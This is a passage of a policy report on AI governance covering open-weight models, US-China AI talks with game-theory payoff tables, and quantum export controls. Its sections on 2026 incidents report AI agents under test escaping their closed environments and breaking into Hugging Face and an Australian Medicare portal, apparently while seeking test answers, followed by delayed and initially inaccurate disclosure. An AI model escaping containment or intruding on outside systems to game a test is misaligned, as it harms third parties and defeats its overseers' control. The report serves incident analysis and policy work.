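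Both figures give a rough idea of how long restraint by a few firms can last. They don't show exactly when a particular dangerous ability will become available to everyone, because a model can do well on general tests and still be poor at, say, laboratory biology. If Epoch AI's gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills by October or November, six or seven months after Anthropic held it back.

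Those months were still useful, because software makers could repair flaws before attackers had the same tools. A delay helps less against biological weapons, because the human body's vulnerabilities cannot be fixed the way software flaws can. Governments could use the time to stockpile medicines or require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but the companies' promises do not make them do so. A refusal from Anthropic or OpenAI might delay the four people planning a biological weapon in the earlier example by only a few months.

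Getting more developers to sign the Seoul commitments would help only partly. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was not among the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025. Amazon had signed, and it also publishes Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which Raschka puts about six months behind the closed models. The commitments allow Amazon to publish Ergo as long as the company judges the risk tolerable, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

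Open-weight models also make it less likely that Anthropic's remaining promise to delay will take effect. The company must wait for a strong safety argument only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, and a developer three months behind is probably close enough to end that obligation.

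## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents across borders

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into a health-statistics portal of the Australian government and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had seen patient records. But OpenAI took nearly 12 weeks to tell Australia about the first break-in, and no law required it to do so. Governments must already warn each other about dangerous disease outbreaks. A similar duty for AI would close part of this gap, though it would not have helped during the weeks when nobody had noticed the intrusion.

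### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could hack, so it tested them with some safeguards switched off, in a computer environment that was meant to be closed. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

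Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own AI was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same break-in, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly admitted its part. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

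OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in a related test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. It shut the system down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

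Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A rule against releasing open-weight models would therefore hinder defenders too.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both US companies, so the same country's police and courts could deal with both. The other break-in crossed a border. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to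 get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face case prompted it to review old tests. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, the same day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds, citing the *Guardian*, that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese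 announced the breach two days later.

In Australian time, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and at least 29 more to report it. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after it arrived, so Australia's own procedures added to the delay. The government had not detected the intrusion on its own, and Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that officials are investigating why. On 24 July, five weeks after the intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) even published advice about the Hugging Face case.

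OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Its first notice was still inaccurate despite the extra weeks. The September email told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. By the end of the month, the company listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It also named three other public bodies whose websites or data its models had used in less serious ways. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

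Other companies had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. More cases may emerge, since OpenAI is reviewing its tests back to November 2025.

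### Which existing laws applied

Computer-crime laws usually punish a person who knowingly enters a system without permission. A court cannot convict a model, and OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. No court has tested that view because the federal police did not investigate, saying nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face did go to law enforcement, but its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would still raise questions about liability and disclosure.

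The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not help Australia because, even if it covers tests before release, the reports go to Brussels and Australian agencies have no right to see them. The duty has not guaranteed openness inside Europe either. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters had reported it, although some of its employees had known for weeks.

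International law offers Australia little more. A state is responsible mainly for the actions of its own officials and of people acting on its instructions, and nothing suggests that the US government directed OpenAI's tests. States must also not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for damage to British warships and the deaths of sailors, because it must have known about mines in its waters and did not warn the ships. That comes close to a duty to notify, but it depends on what the government knew, and there is no public evidence that the US government knew of the Australian intrusion before Australia did.

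In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report a breach by their agents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### A duty to report unusual events

The International Health Regulations of 2005 are a possible model for an international rule. They bind nearly every state, and the World Health Organization (WHO) administers them. Each state keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When a worrying event occurs, officials ask whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.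 A state with evidence of an unusual event that might become an international emergency must also share what it knows, "irrespective of origin or source".

That phrase would suit AI well, because at first the victim often can't tell an accident from a crime. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker was using a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any, so it was unclear whether a rule limited to accidents would have applied. A rule that covers unusual events whatever their cause would also help somewhat against malicious actors. Criminals will not report themselves, but their victim's government would have to, and other countries could then look for the same attack.

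If such a rule had bound the United States in August 2026, US law would first have had to require OpenAI to report the intrusion to the US government. If OpenAI had done so within a day of recording the intrusion, and the US government had told the Australian government within another day, Australia would have heard by about 14 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The warning would also have gone to an office staffed around the clock. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. That would take a rule requiring companies to monitor their tests properly.

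The strongest reason for doubt is the response to COVID-19 in 2020. The WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a local health authority's website, and it declared an international emergency a month later. Most governments then acted on their own. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, point out that the WHO had no enforcement powers and that disputes over the origin of the disease made cooperation harder. The official death toll passed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

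Governments have reasons to report disease outbreaks late, since their neighbours may close the border. A government whose leading AI company had caused a serious accident might fear for the company's sales, or for the secrecy of a model with military uses. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, which has withdrawn from the WHO and would be wary of a similar body for AI. But the problems in the Australian case were mostly slowness and a badly chosen address. A deadline and a list of contacts can fix those much more easily than they can make a government admit something it wants to hide.

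No organisation does this work for AI at present. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Hugging Face case, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), draws on a press article published after OpenAI had disclosed the case. The entry could not have served as a warning of the Australian intrusion in August.

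Two governments could set up a hotline much faster than nearly 200 states could agree on a treaty, and the United States has proposed a channel to China for AI incidents that threaten national security. The usual precedent is the line between Washington and Moscow that followed the Cuban missile crisis. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that this precedent fits only part of the problem. A few states keep nuclear weapons in known places under military command, whereas developers all over the world use the same AI models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models, Chinese models handle about two-thirds of the traffic from what the company calls the Global South.

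A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped the Australian government. It would be most useful if an American company's agent strayed into a Chinese military network, where officers might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack and have little time to decide how to respond.

### Whether only a crisis produces agreement

In their March 2026 paper, published three months before the first of these break-ins, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global coordination on AI is nearly impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The United States does not want to constrain its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. Governments are also far weaker than the companies they would have to supervise. The EU set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI Act, while industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending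 of the largest computing companies at $527 billion.

The rest of the argument comes from history, supported by interviews with experts. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. In 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks as a result, but the attack led to very little international governance because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 was far worse than either crisis, but it produced almost no lasting system for dealing with similar threats. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to agreement when it harms all the major powers about equally, its causes are clear, people trust the experts in the field, and suitable institutions already exist.

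Three cases chosen for their variety cannot show how often crises lead to agreement, or that only crises do. States agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention without a biological attack forcing them to. The history of notification rules, however, fits the argument well. States began revising the old health regulations in 1995 and finished only after the SARS epidemic of 2003. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

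Wilkinson and colleagues want similar preparation for AI. Governments would draft agreements in advance, in parts they could combine to suit the emergency, and decide which dangers would trigger them. National AI safety institutes would have a formal role in a crisis, companies and governments would keep emergency channels open, and engineers would develop ways to shut down a model quickly. The Australian case supports giving the institutes a formal role. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, but the institute, like the prime minister's office, learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI's email.

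These incidents have prompted some governments to act, though they were nowhere near catastrophic. Albanese called the Medicare breach minor. On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, whose findings the government has kept private. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, but Albanese has promised to require it. He also plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, in a bill due in 2027. Companies that report on time would probably get some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to report. The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm, which could mean prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the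 harm.

The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised an Australian task force with independent experts to improve coordination between developers and governments. Neither step requires one country to warn another. As after WannaCry, the clearest changes so far are national. Australia can probably make OpenAI report intrusions there because the company wants to do business there. A smaller state that AI companies could easily do without would find it much harder to impose the same requirement.

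## The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a framework for frontier AI would achieve little without both. Their leaders have publicly agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit what either country builds. The channel was still not working in mid-November. The newest promise, to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, comes from an American official's account and not from a joint document.

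### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held the first meeting of an official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, an article in the newsletter Sinocism. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, said that American experts came to the dialogue to discuss safety, while their Chinese counterparts focused on export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. McGuire concluded that Beijing's first priority was catching up, according to the technology site Tech Times (2026).

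In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI, because it concerns a single decision and both presidents endorsed it. But it includes no means of verification, and satellite images cannot show whether a person or a machine makes a decision inside a command bunker. It also leaves both countries free to use AI in the early-warning systems that a president relies on to judge whether an attack is under way.

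Trump raised the subject with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find flaws in every major operating system. The summit produced no formal agreement on AI. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When the reporters asked what kind, he mentioned "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead".

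Before the summit, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that the two countries share a benchmark for the AI models that officials might consult in a crisis. Tech Times reports that in CSIS's tests, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose an escalatory option in nearly 45% of simulated foreign policy crises. Qwen2 was already an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. A shared benchmark would still suit rivals, because each government could run the same test on its own models without handing them over.

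### The Washington summit and the incident channel

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, and this time both governments put the results in writing.

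The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet contains the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text uses only "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline but could matter in a treaty, since researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

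Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face that summer would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

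Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, which the United States still lacks at the federal level. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The two militaries have a separate plan for that kind of emergency. In September, they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

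CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters afterwards that the dialogue would not slow American companies. "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," he said. He thought the country led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and did not want the two to open up their technology to each other: "When you're leading, you don't open it up." Trump's remarks are consistent with the September texts, which contain no promise to slow down or share technology, but they show how far the talks were from a limit on frontier models.

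### Shenzhen and the planned dialogue

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The incident channel was not yet operational. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reported that the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That can work if the right officials are available, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage before they respond.

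Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The only joint text on security from that day is a declaration by China, Russia and the United States, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. In four short points, the three presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI.

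In China's account of the separate meeting with Trump, Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for ensuring that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). His statement does not record a promise by either president.

The American accounts came the next day and went further. Trump announced at the White House that the two countries were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what these would be, when negotiators would work them out or how the two countries would apply them. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written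 statements released after the talks included this agreement.

Bessent also gave two versions of the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both a broad version, that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and a narrower one, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broad version would forbid a ship's gun from firing at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval, even if there was no time to ask. The narrow version would allow the gun to fire, but might also allow many smaller attacks that nobody had approved.

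Even a clear rule on "major" operations would not settle what counts as human involvement. An officer with ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation is involved, but may have no way to judge it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

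It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, which could mean a formal session or a few minutes of conversation between the presidents. Reports by KJZZ and VOA after the summit describe what the leaders said about AI but do not mention a session of the dialogue. The two leaders have another opportunity to talk in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

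### The American lead and Chinese chips

The two governments want different things from these talks. The United States wants protection against accidents and attacks while it stays ahead. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, similarly says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. China wants to catch up and objects to the export controls that make this harder.

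Chips are the main obstacle. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls the company's second tier, is the most powerful chip that Chinese companies can buy with a US licence. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy it, but none had received any. The conditions were unattractive because a quarter of the revenue would go to the US Treasury and the chips had to pass through American territory on their way to China. Beijing also appeared to be discouraging purchases, partly so that companies would invest in Chinese chips, according to Tech Times. In November Bessent still saw few orders.

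China therefore objects to the controls but is not rushing to buy the chips they allow. This makes sense if its government expects Washington to change the rules again. A company that built its data centres around American chips could lose its supply in the next dispute, whereas it could count on getting more Chinese chips, though they are worse. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but he acknowledged that China would then make its own.

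On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, including on chips they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules. A day earlier, the State Department had announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration includes working together against the smuggling of sensitive technology.

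These controls probably limit Chinese AI development more than any agreement on AI safety does, and they don't require China's consent. But they are a poor safety measure, because they restrict careful Chinese laboratories as much as careless ones and don't restrict the American laboratories that have most of the chips. They also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that any American proposal to slow AI development is another attempt to hold China back.

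### Why each side might race

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can show when such suspicion is enough to prevent an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the philosophers who wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025), start with the reasoning of people who want their country to race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A country races if its main aim in AI policy is to get there before anyone else. Applied to the United States and China, their table of payoffs looks like this, with higher numbers better for the country concerned:

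| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 points by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not solve this, because each side would gain by breaking it whatever the other did.

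The table leaves out the danger that racing creates for everyone. Suppose that each country that races adds to the risk of a disaster that would harm both, and that this added risk costs each of them 1.5 points. That could stand for a 1% chance of a disaster worth 150 points. If one country races, both lose 1.5 points, and if both race, both lose 3:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
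| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US −1.5, China 2.5 |
| US races | US 2.5, China −1.5 | US −1, China −1 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too (3 points instead of 2.5). Neither country would gain by breaking an agreement that the other was keeping. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing (−1 instead of −1.5). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and will settle for a hare if either doubts the other.

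The tables differ only in the size of the shared loss. If the loss were 0.5 points per racing country, racing alone would still bring 3.5 points, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one when the loss reaches 1 point per racing country. Above 2 points, each country does best by holding back even if the other races.

If the loss is between 1 and 2 points, the result depends on trust. With a loss of 1.5, each country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. With a loss of 1.2, it needs to be at least 80% sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers in such tables seriously, and nobody knows how many points a disaster should subtract. The more dangerous both governments believe racing to be, the less they need to trust each other, and this pattern is more reliable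 than the exact figures.

### Whether restraint is rational for both countries

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the tables above, this is always true if the shared loss is more than 2 points. Between 1 and 2 points, it is true only if each side expects the other to comply, and below 1 it is false. Their claim therefore depends on how much danger the two governments see.

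Trump does not appear to see enough danger. VOA reports that in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". If he believes that, he is still playing the game shown in the first table. Xi has spoken more about keeping AI under control, but if McGuire is right about China's priorities, Xi's government behaves in much the same way. Warnings from scientists could change the game if leaders believed them, even if the technology stayed the same.

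Both tables treat the two countries as equals, but a lead also matters. Suppose the United States expects to win a race and so values it at 3.5 points instead of 2, before subtracting the shared loss. With a loss of 1.5 per racing country, it would need to be 80% sure of Chinese compliance before holding back, instead of 50%. If the loss were below 0.25, it would prefer a race to an agreement that both sides kept perfectly. This expected advantage may best explain Trump's remark about brakes. His estimate of the lead looks high compared with the three-month gap that Raschka found for the best Chinese open-weight model, although American companies have stronger unreleased models.

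In a darker version of the game, one racing country is enough to cause the disaster, so a second adds no danger. A country whose rival is already racing would then gain 2 points by racing too, however terrible the disaster. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation the "suicide region", where both governments understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The article concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk. That follows only if each side is convinced that the other will race. If each expected restraint and the loss was more than 1 point, holding back would still be better.

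More elaborate models also give mixed results. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models a single round between the two countries and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation in simpler games by letting players punish cheating. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, similarly reports that self-interest can favour a moratorium over racing under certain conditions.

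Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing mainly because they think it overstates the benefits of winning and understates the danger. The winner might not be able to dominate the loser, and a country that feared being dominated might start a war to prevent it, which would make being ahead dangerous. They accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible. They also point out that a country's behaviour affects what its rival does. The new chip rules and Trump's remarks may therefore have made China more likely to race, just as China's efforts to catch up strengthen the case in Washington for the rules.

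Supporters of racing reasonably argue that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, so a slower race could also slow safety research. If so, holding back would reduce the danger by less than the tables assume. But safety researchers also need time to study each model before the next one arrives, so this is a weak argument for racing at full speed.

These models all treat each country as a single player, but The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* points out that companies face the same dilemma among themselves. An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to bind companies through domestic law. It would also give some companies an excuse to do what their leaders already say they want.

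### Agreements that do not depend on trust

McGuire has argued that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and wants any talks to be limited to safety while the United States keeps the export controls that preserve its lead. The 2024 dialogue gives this view some support, although the evidence comes from the American side and Chinese officials may have considered chips a legitimate subject. Even so, McGuire said after the September summit that talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, but that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA.

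The strongest replies take the distrust between the two governments as given. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that cooperating with China on AI safety is in the United States' security interest and does not require it to trust China, share frontier models or slow its own development. The argument is convincing for the incident channel, because both governments would want to keep an accident from looking like an attack. Beijing might not believe an American warning, but a quick warning with technical details that Chinese engineers could check would be better than none.

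A limit on development is harder, because cheating could bring a large advantage. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models trying to manipulate their tests. If these signs showed that dangerous abilities were developing faster than safeguards, the countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman, who once chaired Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each country is better off complying.

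The payoffs show how this could work even when leaders do not believe the danger is very great. With a shared loss of 0.5 points, a country that raced alone would get 3.5 points, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Suppose the other side had a 30% chance of detecting the cheating and could impose a penalty worth 2 points. The expected penalty would be 0.6 points, so cheating would bring only 2.9 points, less than keeping the agreement. Even imperfect monitoring could therefore partly substitute for trust.

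Both countries can already impose such penalties. China can withhold rare earths, metals that American industry needs, and the United States can restrict chips or raise tariffs. However, they already use these tools in ordinary trade disputes, and China has little reason to comply with an agreement if it expects new chip controls either way. For the threat to work, Washington would have to be willing to hold off on some controls as long as China kept its side of the agreement, but it has so far kept chip controls out of the AI talks.

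MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend that experts exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, without binding commitments or concessions. They would exclude export controls, access to advanced American models and open-source AI, because arguments over these could wreck the talks. Their approach is the most likely to produce regular meetings, but it leaves out open-source AI, the issue that matters most if a small group is planning a biological weapon. Such a group needs only one capable open-weight model from either country. Even if American and Chinese experts agreed on an excellent test for biological dangers, a company could still publish a model that failed it.

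## The blocked attempt to agree export controls on quantum computers

Governments have used the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on export controls since 1996. In late 2023, Russia vetoed adding quantum computers to its common control list. Britain, the United States, the EU and others have since adopted similar controls of their own. These make it harder for China and Russia to buy quantum hardware, but don't limit what its owners do with it.

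### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, Ukraine and most of the EU, but not China. The members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member decides under its own law whether to license a particular sale. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* explains that the arrangement replaced a Cold War committee whose members could block one another's exports, a power the arrangement's members do not have.

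The lists bind members politically but not legally, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A member that sold a listed machine to a dangerous buyer would not break any treaty. Members exchange information about sales, but they have no inspectors and keep their discussions confidential. They make every decision by consensus, so each of the 42 members has a veto.

### Russia's veto

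*Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a SIPRI study (Krelina, 2025), reports that Russia blocked proposals to add quantum computers and their components to the dual-use list, and links this to wider geopolitical tensions. Russia also had a more specific reason to object, since many of the other members would use the list against it. *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology* (Gorman and Pugh, 2026) notes that in May 2023 the G7 countries and the EU restricted exports to Russia of "devices utilizing quantum properties" because of its war in Ukraine.

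They cannot easily expel Russia, which would not vote for its own removal. According to an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024), Russia values its membership partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its economy or security.

The veto has not stopped all the arrangement's work. In December 2025 the members updated their entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors from the list because they no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not mention quantum computers among the changes. Members can reach consensus on items that none of them feels strongly about, but a common list is most useful for the technologies that rivals most want to obtain. The members' next annual meeting is due in Vienna in December 2026.

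### The test for a quantum computer

Britain changed its own rules in March 2024, and several other European countries, Japan and Canada introduced similar controls around that time. The United States began reviewing controls on emerging technologies, including quantum technology, in 2018, and officials proposed a specific control on quantum computers in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule in September 2024 in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). Lawfare attributes the delay to poor coordination between agencies and a fear that acting alone would hurt American competitiveness.

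The US rule combines a measure of a quantum computer's size with a measure of its qubits' quality. The first is the number of working physical qubits that the operator can fully control and that can interact with one another, directly or through other qubits. The second is the average error rate of the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) operation, which flips one qubit if a second qubit is 1 and leaves it alone if the second is 0. A long calculation contains many such operations, so errors accumulate. The chance of at least one error reaches about 50% after 350 operations at an error rate of 0.2%, and after about 6,900 operations at 0.01%.

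| Working physical qubits | An export licence is required if the C-NOT error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 350–499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | any rate |

The permitted quality falls as machines grow because a large machine can use some of its qubits to reduce or correct errors in the others. The rule does not cover quantum annealers, which are more specialised machines that search for good solutions by settling into a low-energy state.

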